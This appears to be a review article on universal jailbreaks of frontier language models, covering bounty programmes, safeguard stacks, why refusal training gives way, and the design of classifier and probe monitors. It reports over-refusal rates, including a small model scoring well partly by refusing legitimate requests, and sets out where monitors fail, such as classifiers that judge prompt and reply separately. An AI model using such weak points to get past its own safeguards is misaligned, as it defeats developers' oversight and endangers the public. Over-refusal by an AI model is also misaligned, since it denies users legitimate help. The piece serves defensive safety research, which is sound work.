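# Universal jailbreaks in frontier language models: how they are found, rated and patched

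## What is a universal jailbreak, and what does it have to defeat?

Companies that sell access to large language models train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help making a nerve agent, and add other software around the models to catch what the training misses. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that these safeguards are meant to block. Some jailbreaks are narrow because their wording gets an answer to one question but fails on the next. A universal jailbreak works across many prohibited requests without the attacker redesigning it for each one.

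Developers and testers do not all mean the same thing by "jailbreak". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, uses the word for a prompt that gets round refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline. The jailbreak scores in that part of the card therefore come from the model alone, without filters or monitors. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, uses the word for any technique that gets past a developer's protections, including filters and monitors. This wider sense is better for judging danger, because outside attackers never have access to a commercial service's model without those protections, and a prompt that works on the model alone in a laboratory test may get nothing from the product.

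### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Jailbreaks and prompt injections share many techniques but differ in who the attacker is. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes a jailbreak as an attack by the primary user, who writes to the model directly and wants something it should not give. Coaxing a chatbot into explaining how to culture a dangerous bacterium is one example. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read while working for somebody else, such as a web page or an email, and the victim is often the user. For example, an attacker might hide a line in an email so that the recipient's AI assistant forwards her inbox. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares prompt injection to phishing. Training a model to trust its user over third parties helps against indirect prompt injection but not against jailbreaks,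 because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak.

The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" overlap, though. NIST and OpenAI both also use "direct" prompt injection to mean that the user's own text overrides the application developer's instructions, and an attacker can put a jailbreak inside a planted document. NIST separates universal attacks, which work on a range of separate queries, from transferable ones, which work on models other than the one they were built for, so a universal jailbreak may work on only one model.

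### Why one answer is worth little

Severe misuse usually takes many exchanges. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model Sol and two others in its family, OpenAI says it worries less about a single response getting past one layer of defence. It hypothesises that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over several steps, so frequent refusals or bans would get in the way.

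*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets out what a non-expert would need from a model for it to make a real difference. The answers must be reliable, since a novice cannot tell right ones from wrong ones. The model must also help with the vast majority of the novice's questions and give specific detail where general knowledge would not be enough. A single lucky jailbreak may produce that detail, but it cannot provide reliable answers to most of the questions.

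Cybersecurity attacks take even more steps. OpenAI estimates that meaningful attack work takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and argues that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the model's performance drops and the attacker's effort grows exponentially. Whether the growth is exponential depends on what happens after a refusal. Consider a 30-turn job and a jailbreak that works on any given turn 80% of the time. If a single refusal ends the run, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.8³⁰, or about one in 800, and each additional turn cuts that probability by a fifth. If the attacker can retry the failed turn, the job takes about 38 attempts on average instead of 30, which is little deterrent. Retries become a serious obstacle only if another part of the system counts them, and a reliable universal jailbreak produces few failures to count.

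The argument is weaker for experts, because someone who already has a laboratory and lacks one step may need only one good answer. OpenAI lists direct help to experts as an additional scenario of concern.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to draw answers to all ten biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get the same ten answers with several prompts. The harmful information is the same in both cases, so the extra $15,000 is for finding one prompt that can be reused across all the questions.

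### How many requests is "many"?

The definitions differ on whether they specify how many requests an attack must succeed on. OpenAI defines a universal jailbreak as one that can succeed across many different prohibited requests without being redesigned, but gives no number. FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, describes a test with five domains of 72 requests each. An attack needs to pass in only one domain. A response counts as a success when automated graders judge that it complies, addresses the request, and contains at least half of the harmful content on a checklist written for that request.

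OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set a different test, which was to find one prompt that gets answers to all five questions on a fixed list, from a clean chat and without setting off moderation. The prize was again $25,000. OpenAI (2026) doubled it in July when it extended the programme to GPT-5.6.

A hypothetical attack that works on 16 of 20 prohibited requests, with no change to the method between them, is universal by OpenAI's definition, because 16 is many on any reading. Under the same definition, it is unclear whether an attack that worked on four would be universal.

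By FAR.AI's rule the attack is universal too, at 80%. This holds even if the 20 requests come from several domains, because an overall rate of 80% means at least one domain is at 80% or above. But one fewer success would put the rate at exactly 75%, and it is unclear whether that would count, because Timm and colleagues write "greater than 75%" in one place and "at least 75%" in another. Twenty requests are also a small sample. Sixteen successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 58% and 92%, so the attack could well fall below the threshold in a rerun on the full 72 requests.

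The attack would fail as a bounty entry if the list consisted of those 20 requests, because four remain unanswered. Real lists are shorter, which improves its chances. If the organisers drew five questions at random from the 20, the attack would have a 28% chance of clearing all five. With ten questions, the chance would be 4%. Other things being equal, OpenAI's move from ten questions for GPT-5 to five for GPT-5.5 made it easier for an imperfect attack to succeed.

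All of this depends on what counts as a successful answer, and there is no agreed standard. Sharma and colleagues require highly detailed and specific information across the "vast majority" of queries in a domain. In their own bounty, they scored answers against two thresholds, a lower one of half the detail an unrestricted model gives and a stricter one of roughly the same detail. Some of the 16 successes might not count under the stricter threshold.

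A report that no universal jailbreak was found means little without the threshold used to define one. OpenAI's automated search against GPT-5.6 found what the company describes as its best universal jailbreak. With all safeguards running, but before OpenAI added further protections, it succeeded on 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity work. It would not have counted as universal under a 75% rule, though the comparison is rough because OpenAI ran the attack over hundreds of tool calls, while FAR.AI's requests take a message or two.

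### The safeguard stack

The layers of protection together make up the safeguard stack. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol's stack in some detail. Suppose a user with an ordinary account asks Sol to chain several software flaws into a working attack on someone else's live system.

1. **Model refusal.** OpenAI has trained Sol to decline requests of this kind, and to go on declining when the user dresses them up. If the refusal holds, the attacker gets nothing.
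2. **Input classifier.** A classifier is a separate model that judges whether a prompt or a response is prohibited. In OpenAI's system a fast one first checks whether the conversation touches on cybersecurity or biology at all, and escalates it if so.
3. **Activation classifier.** While Sol writes, another classifier reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. If the pattern looks dangerous, the system pauses the answer until a separate check has either blocked or released it.
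4. **Output classifier.** A slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, compares the response with a list of threats and blocks what falls in the high-risk part.
5. **Account review.** Repeated attempts can send the account to automated and sometimes human reviewers, who may restrict, suspend or ban it.

What the stack allows also depends on the user's access. A verified security researcher can apply for Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme under which the stack allows more dual-use work, meaning work useful to both defenders and attackers. The user in the example does not have this access.

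Other developers arrange the parts differently. Sharma and colleagues, for example, use one classifier on the prompt and another that scores the output at every token (roughly, every word) and can stop the response midway.

How much protection each extra layer adds depends on whether the layers fail together. Suppose an attack gets past the model's refusal one time in ten and past the classifiers one time in ten. If the two failures are independent, a harmful answer comes out one time in a hundred. If whatever gets past the refusal also gets past the classifiers, the figure stays near one in ten. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to keep them from failing together, but NIST warns that detection systems may still fail in the same places as the models they monitor. Account review differs from the other layers because it covers many conversations, so it can detect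 the repeated use that makes a universal jailbreak valuable to an attacker.

### Strong on some subjects, weak on others

Developers apply these layers unevenly. Timm and colleagues note that biological weapons and offensive cybersecurity have received the most safeguard effort, and chemistry is usually grouped with biology. These areas get more attention partly because they could cause so much harm. The cyber scenarios OpenAI plans for include an intrusion into industrial control systems and a multi-billion-dollar attack on international banking.

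Another reason is that models have become good enough to matter in both areas. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in each under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra one level higher, "Critical", for cybersecurity. This means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws and build exploits for many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating requires OpenAI to provide stronger safeguards during development and before release.

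Using classifiers to protect every prohibited topic in the same way would take a lot of computing power and block some legitimate work. Developers have accepted these drawbacks in biology and security, where dangerous questions look a lot like professional ones.

As a result, a model can be very hard to jailbreak on one subject and easy on another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model on other harmful categories. He calls time a rough measure, and the figures are a year old, but a thirtyfold gap is large even allowing for a lot of imprecision.

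OpenAI's design suggests how such a gap arises. The first-tier classifier for severe risks escalates only biological, chemical and cyber content, so a request for abusive text, for example, faces fewer safeguards once it gets past the model's refusal. Davies uses the same contrast to explain why a system card can accurately describe a model as robust even though people post toxic output from it on social media within days. FAR.AI's testers reason that a model that fails on well-defended subjects is probably weak elsewhere too. But a strong result on biology is not evidence of how the model handles fraud or harassment.

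### From discovery to retest

Developers handle a successful jailbreak in a fairly regular order. First, the company's own red team (people or programs with permission to attack the system), an outside tester or a bounty hunter discovers it. The finder then sends a report, often under a confidentiality agreement. Engineers try to reproduce the attack, because they can't fix an effect that nobody can repeat. Someone rates how serious it is. There is no common scale yet, and in September 2026 OpenAI was working with other companies to define one. The developer then makes a patch, which may change the model, a classifier or a policy. Finally, testers run the attack again on the repaired system. They may also keep it for regression testing, which means rerunning old jailbreaks on each new model or safeguard version to check that they still fail.

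In practice the stages overlap. Four private red-teaming organisations spent more than a month attacking GPT-5.6, and OpenAI changed its safeguards in response as they worked. The UK AI Security Institute also went through several rounds of attacks and safeguard changes. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

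## Why does refusal training give way under repeated attack?

A model trained to refuse prohibited requests will refuse most people who ask outright. It is much less reliable against someone who keeps rephrasing the request, partly because of what the training rewards.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text. At that stage it will continue a dangerous question about as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it to behave like an assistant, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it requests paired with good replies, some of which are refusals, and adjust its parameters to make those replies more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The grader may be a person, a model that has learned people's preferences, or a model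 that applies a written policy.

The reinforcement-learning step commonly looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a request from the training set, y is the model's reply and r is the grader's score. The second term penalizes the model for moving too far from π₀, the model before this step, and β sets the size of the penalty. E is an average over the training requests. This matters for jailbreaks because an attacker needs only one input on which the model fails, and a model can have a nearly perfect average while still giving full answers to inputs that never came up in training.

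The grader also has to penalize over-refusal, meaning refusal of legitimate requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get the top safety score. For biology, OpenAI mixes real user traffic with synthetic examples that start from threat scenarios, and adds extra training near the boundary between what the model should refuse and what it should answer. For cybersecurity, it has added simulated environments where the model works as an agent and learns to act safely as well as reply safely.

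### Helpfulness competes with safety

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the first widely used account of why refusal training fails. It proposed two causes, and attacks designed around them worked against the leading models of the day on nearly every prompt tested.

The first cause is competition between objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These objectives usually favour the same reply, but an attacker can write a request for which the first two favour a harmful one. The outcome then depends on which part of the training was stronger. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had already described this tension in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), where models that learned harmlessness too thoroughly became evasive.

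OpenAI's biology scores show the same tension in recent models. OpenAI measured them on the model alone, without classifiers, using a mixture of synthetic prompts, red-team prompts and real traffic. It published the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 figures with GPT-5.6, and the Astra figures two months later. Both system cards give identical numbers for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they appear to use the same test.

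| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Dual-use requests handled safely | Benign requests not over-refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but refused three benign requests in ten. GPT-5.6 Sol almost stopped over-refusing, but its failures on severe requests rose from 4.2% to 5.7%, which OpenAI called a slight safety regression. Astra's failures on severe requests fell to 0.2%. It over-refused twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol (2.2% against 1.1%), but about a quarter as often as GPT-5.5. Preventing harmful answers and avoiding over-refusal do compete, but better training can improve both at once.

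The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found a larger increase in wrongly refused requests when it tested the two models with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of benign requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. Some of that difference may come from the classifiers. Even so, a working biologist would notice refusals of benign requests rising from 1% to nearly 5%.

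### Safety training covers less than the model understands

The second cause that Wei and colleagues proposed is that safety training covers far fewer kinds of writing than general training, which takes in nearly every kind. A request can therefore arrive in a form that the model understands well but was never trained to refuse. Their strongest evidence is that some attacks that worked on GPT-4 failed on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could not make sense of the input. If this account is right, a more capable model has more ways to fail unless its safety training expands with its abilities.

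Later work has qualified this. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI taught reasoning models the text of the safety policy and trained them to reason about it before replying. They reported that this carried over to languages and formats missing from the safety data. This is plausible, since a model that works out what a request is for depends less on having seen its wording before. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that fixed disguises almost never worked on two recent Claude models, while attacks that adapted to refusals still sometimes did, usually within a step or two. The mismatch that Wei and colleagues described has therefore narrowed a good deal for known disguises, but less for attackers who can look for new ones.

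### Refusal may rest on very little

Two further explanations concern what the training changes inside the model.

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues compared models before and after safety training. The two versions differed mostly in the first few tokens of their replies to harmful requests. When the researchers gave a model without safety training the opening words of a refusal, it usually carried on refusing. Safety training had apparently taught the models mainly how to begin a reply, which would explain why little stops a model from completing a harmful reply once an attack gets it past the opening.

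In the same paper, the researchers tested a remedy by training models on replies that start with harmful content and then turn into refusals. This made the models harder to break by several kinds of attack, so shallow refusal is at least partly a fault of the training data rather than inherent to language models. The finding may apply less to current reasoning models, which write a long private chain of thought before the visible reply, so their decision to refuse need not depend on the reply's first words.

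In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues found that one direction, a particular pattern in a model's internal activations, largely controlled refusal in each of 13 open models. When they removed it, the models mostly stopped refusing, and when they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests too. The experiment requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service do not have, so it is only indirectly relevant to ordinary jailbreaks. But if most refusals depend on one narrow feature, then prompts that look nothing alike can all succeed by suppressing it, and one such prompt may work for many requests.

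In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that each control refusal, some of them independent of one another. The single-direction account was therefore too simple, though a handful of directions is still a small target in a model with thousands of dimensions. Like the work on first tokens, these experiments used open models much weaker than today's flagships, so it is unclear how far the results apply to GPT-6 Astra.

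### The arithmetic of trying again

If each attempt independently gets a harmful answer with probability p, the model refuses all n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, which gives p = 0.085. At that rate, it has a 41% chance of refusing all of 10 attempts and about a 1% chance of refusing all of 50. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so its chance of refusing all of 10 attempts is about 0.5%. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, which is about 12 for Astra and between two and three for Sol.

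By this measure, a model needs a very high refusal rate to withstand many attempts. To have a 90% chance of surviving 1,000, it would have to fail less than once in about 9,500. Small errors in p also change the result substantially. OpenAI gives a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra's cyber score, and over that range the chance of surviving 50 attempts runs from 0.2% to nearly 6%.

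The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to work, but real attempts are neither. OpenAI's 8.5% is the share of a varied set of prompts that got through, not the chance that any given request gets through on each attempt. If half of all requests got through 17% of the time and the other half never did, the average would still be 8.5%. But for a request picked at random, the model's chance of refusing every attempt would be 58% instead of 41% after 10 attempts, and 50% instead of 1% after 50. In the extreme case, where 8.5% of requests always get through and the rest never do, that chance stays at 91.5% however many attempts the attacker makes.

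In general, any spread in p around the same average raises the average chance that refusal survives all n attempts, because (1 − p)ⁿ is convex in p (Jensen's inequality). The simple formula therefore overstates the danger from somebody who repeats similar attempts at one request. This fits Franco's tests, where successes came early and later steps added little. If attempts were independent, later steps would have kept succeeding at the same rate on the requests that the model was still refusing.

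Two other kinds of dependence favour the attacker. One is learning, where an attacker uses each refusal to revise the next prompt. This may raise p from one attempt to the next, and if it does, the formula understates the danger.

The other is dependence between requests, which is what makes universal jailbreaks so valuable. Suppose an attacker asks ten prohibited questions, once each, and each attempt has a probability of success of p = 0.085. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is about two in a hundred billion. If one weakness decides all ten, so that the attempts succeed or fail together, the chance is 8.5%. The average refusal rate is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

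### How far has adversarial training moved the limit?

The obvious response to an attacker who searches for the worst case is to put the search into the training. In adversarial training, an attacking program looks for inputs that break the current model, the developer trains the model to handle them safely, and the attacker starts again on the improved model. Madry and colleagues set out the standard form for image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018):

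minimise over θ: E[ max over a in A of L(θ, a(x)) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, L is the loss (high when the model does the wrong thing), and a is an attack that turns the request x into something harder to refuse. The formula still takes an average, but now of worst cases. The set of attacks, A, is hard to specify for text. For images, A can be every change to the picture below a certain size. But nobody can list every way to rephrase a request, so in practice A contains only the attacks that the attacking program finds, and training does not guarantee that the model will resist the rest.

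A high score on the attacks used in training would show only that the model had learned to resist those attacks. OpenAI ran two tests meant to show more than that, both on the model without its other safeguards.

The static test uses a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models, including GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teamer. Half of the prompts in each category come from a held-out attacker, which produced no training data for Astra. OpenAI reports only the combined result for the two halves, but that limits what the held-out result could be. If Astra refused 91.5% overall, it must have refused at least 83% of the held-out prompts, even if it refused all the others. The same reasoning gives a maximum for GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate on the held-out prompts.

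| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol, all prompts | Astra, all prompts | Sol on held-out half, at most | Astra on held-out half, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 11.6% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 20.6% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 43.2% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 100% | 83.0% |

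In biology, the improvement clearly extends to an attacker not used in Astra's training. Even on the least favourable split, Astra's refusal rate on the held-out prompts was at least 75 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The cyber result, which OpenAI featured in its announcement before the release, is less conclusive. The combined figures are compatible with no improvement on the held-out half, although that would be odd given the biology results.

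The table also shows how little an ordinary refusal score reveals about robustness. GPT-5.6 Sol handled 94.3% of severe biology requests safely in the earlier test but refused only 10.3% of the severe biology prompts here. Part of the gap arises because the attackers wrote these prompts to break earlier GPT models. Those models were therefore bound to do badly, and OpenAI warns against reading their scores as typical. The same selection raises Astra's score, because the prompts were fitted to its predecessors. Astra would presumably score below 98% on prompts written against it.

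A model can also score well here by refusing too much. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, refused 87.5% of the cyber prompts, compared with 79.8% for the larger GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI says some of Luna's higher scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

The multi-turn test is closer to what a determined person does. Attackers talk with the model and change their approach based on its answers. OpenAI scores the result by attacker budget, the number of attempts allowed. With a budget of n, the model passes only if it avoids giving harmful help in all n attempts. The test therefore directly measures how often the model withstands n attempts, without assuming that the attempts are independent.

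In OpenAI's test of this kind, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI called the results directional, not definitive, and noted that when a test allows many attempts, both the model and the grader have to be right every time. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in a hundred, a perfectly safe model will fail a 50-attempt test about 40% of the time.

Astra did better than its predecessors on the multi-turn test. OpenAI used none of the test's attackers in training and describes them as quite different from the ones it did use. This is better evidence of generalisation than the static scores, because the attackers could respond to Astra instead of relying on prompts that had worked on older models. Still, these attackers came from OpenAI's own red-teaming exercises, and an outsider with a new idea may attack in a completely different way.

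### Can refusals be made reliable?

Refusal training may give way under repeated attack because it cannot rule out every prompt that brings out bad behavior. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) argues for a version of this view. It treats a model as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved components and proves, under certain assumptions, that if training leaves the bad component any weight, some prompt can bring it out. The reasoning is essentially Bayes' rule. Each sentence of the prompt that fits the bad component better than the good one raises the odds that the model continues as the bad one.

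A made-up example shows why reducing the bad component's weight helps so little. Suppose each sentence triples the odds in favour of the bad component. If its weight starts at 1%, it becomes the more likely component after five sentences. If training cuts the starting weight 10,000-fold, to one in a million, it takes 13 sentences, only eight more.

The theorem shows that such a prompt exists, but not how long it takes to find. Training might also make each sentence less effective, which would help much more than reducing the initial weight. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence against investing in such training than it first appears. The experimental results are more worrying. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues overcame most of the 12 published defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one. OpenAI itself says that some universal jailbreaks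 probably exist for any model based on deep learning.

The other reading is that refusals improve with investment, and Astra is the best evidence for it. Within two months of GPT-5.6's release, OpenAI had a model that refused far more of the adversarial biology prompts, did better against attackers it had not trained on, and wrongly refused only about one more benign biology request in a hundred. The arithmetic does not rule out a lower p. OpenAI's stated aim is to make universal jailbreaks take considerable time and effort to find, which does not require an unbreakable model.

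The second reading fits the figures better if it is a claim about cost. It is less convincing as a claim about steady progress, because gains in one model do not automatically carry over to the next. Claude Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 in Franco's tests, although he used a different attacker model against 5.1. OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance fall in both of its November models and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the models' system card (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz judges that this only partly made up for the loss.

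SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading screening. The pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had refused them much more often. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated configurations on 6 November. The updated variant refused every request in the benchmark. A developer can evidently restore lost refusals quickly once somebody points them out. But every variant with full production safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the lapse.

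## What do classifiers and account monitoring add to refusals?

Classifiers could compensate for the lapse in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals because they are separate from the main model. Each performs a single task, so developers can train it heavily on attacks without making the main model worse at other things, and can retrain it after someone finds a way past it. A classifier that checks the reply as the model writes it can also stop a harmful answer partway through, which is what refusal training does worst. Classifiers require extra computing and block some harmless messages.

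### Written rules and two filters

Sharma and colleagues built Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers from a written list of rules, called a constitution, that defines restricted and permitted content. In the version for chemical weapons, restricted content includes purifying controlled chemicals, and permitted content includes explaining common medicines and school chemistry. The rules cover permitted content to limit over-refusal, because a classifier that learned only from harmful examples might block chemistry in general.

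The researchers then had a model without safety training write questions in every category, with harmful and harmless answers. They made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and applying known jailbreaks, and had an automated red-teamer write further attacks. If a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules and generate a new training set without collecting examples by hand.

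From this data they trained two classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies. The second has the harder task, because it has to judge a reply that the model has not finished. At each token t it estimates

p(y = 1 | x₁, …, x_t)

which is the probability that the complete reply will be harmful (y = 1), given the tokens so far. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply. It cannot take back what the user has already read, so a late stop is a partial failure. In a test on about 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, the system stopped too late 1.2% of the time.

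### The 2025 trial

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through a bug bounty. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten prohibited questions. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's abstract uses the low end of that range, "over 3,000 hours". None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. When answers had to be about as detailed as the unrestricted model's, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all of their reports.

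The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it unusable as a product. One report appeared to contain all ten answers, because a bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the reply. The researchers did not count it because the classifier had worked, though a real attacker would still have had the answers.

Other errors probably made the scores overstate how much useful help people got. In many of the best-scoring reports, people had softened the question or drawn out a reply that matched the grading checklist only because it was very long.

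The trial also gives a direct measure of what classifiers add. The researchers took a sample of the participants' prompts and ran them against different combinations of safeguards:

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training looks nearly worthless here partly because of the sample. Participants had often changed the question so much that even an unrestricted model gave little harmful detail, and models are also less likely to refuse a softened question. The drop from 14% to 0.5% is still large.

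A later version was much more practical. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. But this version did not go through the human trial, so the evidence that people could not break the classifiers comes from a different system than the evidence that they were practical for customers. Anthropic has since said that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

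### Judging the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up paper, reports that red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in a first-generation system. An attack counted as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Four of the 13 answered all eight. The system was vulnerable because it judged prompts and replies separately, so an attacker could make each look harmless alone when the harm was apparent only from reading them together.

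The researchers replaced the input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt. This made such attacks harder, but the safeguards needed 50% more computation because a larger model now had to check every reply.

They got the cost down with a cascade. A cheap classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. The cheap one can afford many false alarms, since its flag only leads to a second look. If the two cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange, and a share f goes on to the second, the average cost is

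c₁ + f · c₂

In the first cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second (c₁ ≈ c₂/3) and passed about 10% of traffic on to it (f ≈ 0.1), for a total of about 0.43c₂. The first stage accounted for more than three quarters of that total because it ran on all traffic, so the obvious next step was to reduce its compute to almost nothing.

The researchers did this with a linear probe, the simplest kind of activation classifier. The main model has to compute its activations anyway, and the probe only takes a weighted sum of them:

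z_t = w · a_t + b

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, w and b are numbers learned in training, and a high z_t means harm is likely. For one mid-sized open model, the researchers estimate that computing z_t takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. With c₁ close to zero and f at 5.5%, the formula gives about 0.055c₂, roughly an eighth of the compute used by the earlier cascade, which matches the saving they report.

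A harmful reply and a harmless one may open with the same words. A standard training objective would push the probe towards a score of 50% on those words, even though they are harmless in both replies. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, which lets it score the opening as harmless and raise the score later if the reply turns harmful. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not block a reply.

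In the final system, the probe screens every exchange. For escalated exchanges, the system bases its decision on both the probe's and the classifier's scores, weighted nearly equally. The table compares the four systems that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Relative compute cost | Production traffic refused |
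|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the most solid result. Anthropic puts the final system's cost at roughly 1% on top of running the model.

The measured gain in robustness is based on very few vulnerabilities. If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the two-stage cascade, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one in the table about half the time. The evidence for exchange classifiers is stronger when all three systems that use them are combined. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the first generation, a gap that chance would produce 4–5% of the time. Both comparisons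 assume that the red-teamers were equally skilled and motivated throughout, but the researchers changed the bounty and the questions during testing.

Anthropic says the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the first-generation system in the new paper had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the fall from that rate is about a third.

Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. By the researchers' measure, the bounty had also produced none for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty in which nobody finds a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence about what a specialist team could do.

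### Are probes harder to fool?

Google also uses probes in Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that check prompts for cyber misuse about as accurately as a language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In the paper's cascade, the probe's score is final when it is very low or very high, and a language model classifies the uncertain cases. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave fewer errors than using either alone, although the error bars are wide.

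Long prompts caused trouble for simple probes, which average their scores over the whole prompt. A harmful passage of 100 tokens in a prompt of 10,000 makes up only 1% of that average. Kramár and colleagues got better results with probes that use the highest score from any token or passage.

Google's probing techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. But Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations, which probes read, are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. The two companies tested different things, since Google's probes check only prompts and Anthropic's final system pairs its probe with a classifier that reads the whole exchange. Google's result is still a good reason not to rely on a probe alone.

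Probes save compute, but the better argument for them is that they make different mistakes from separate classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other.

### OpenAI's monitor and its recall

OpenAI built GPT-5.6's monitoring from similar parts. Its activation classifiers can impose a pause, which deals with the problem of stopping too late but adds a delay. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ. It uses them on Sol and Terra but not on Luna, the cheapest of the three. It kept the design for GPT-6 Astra.

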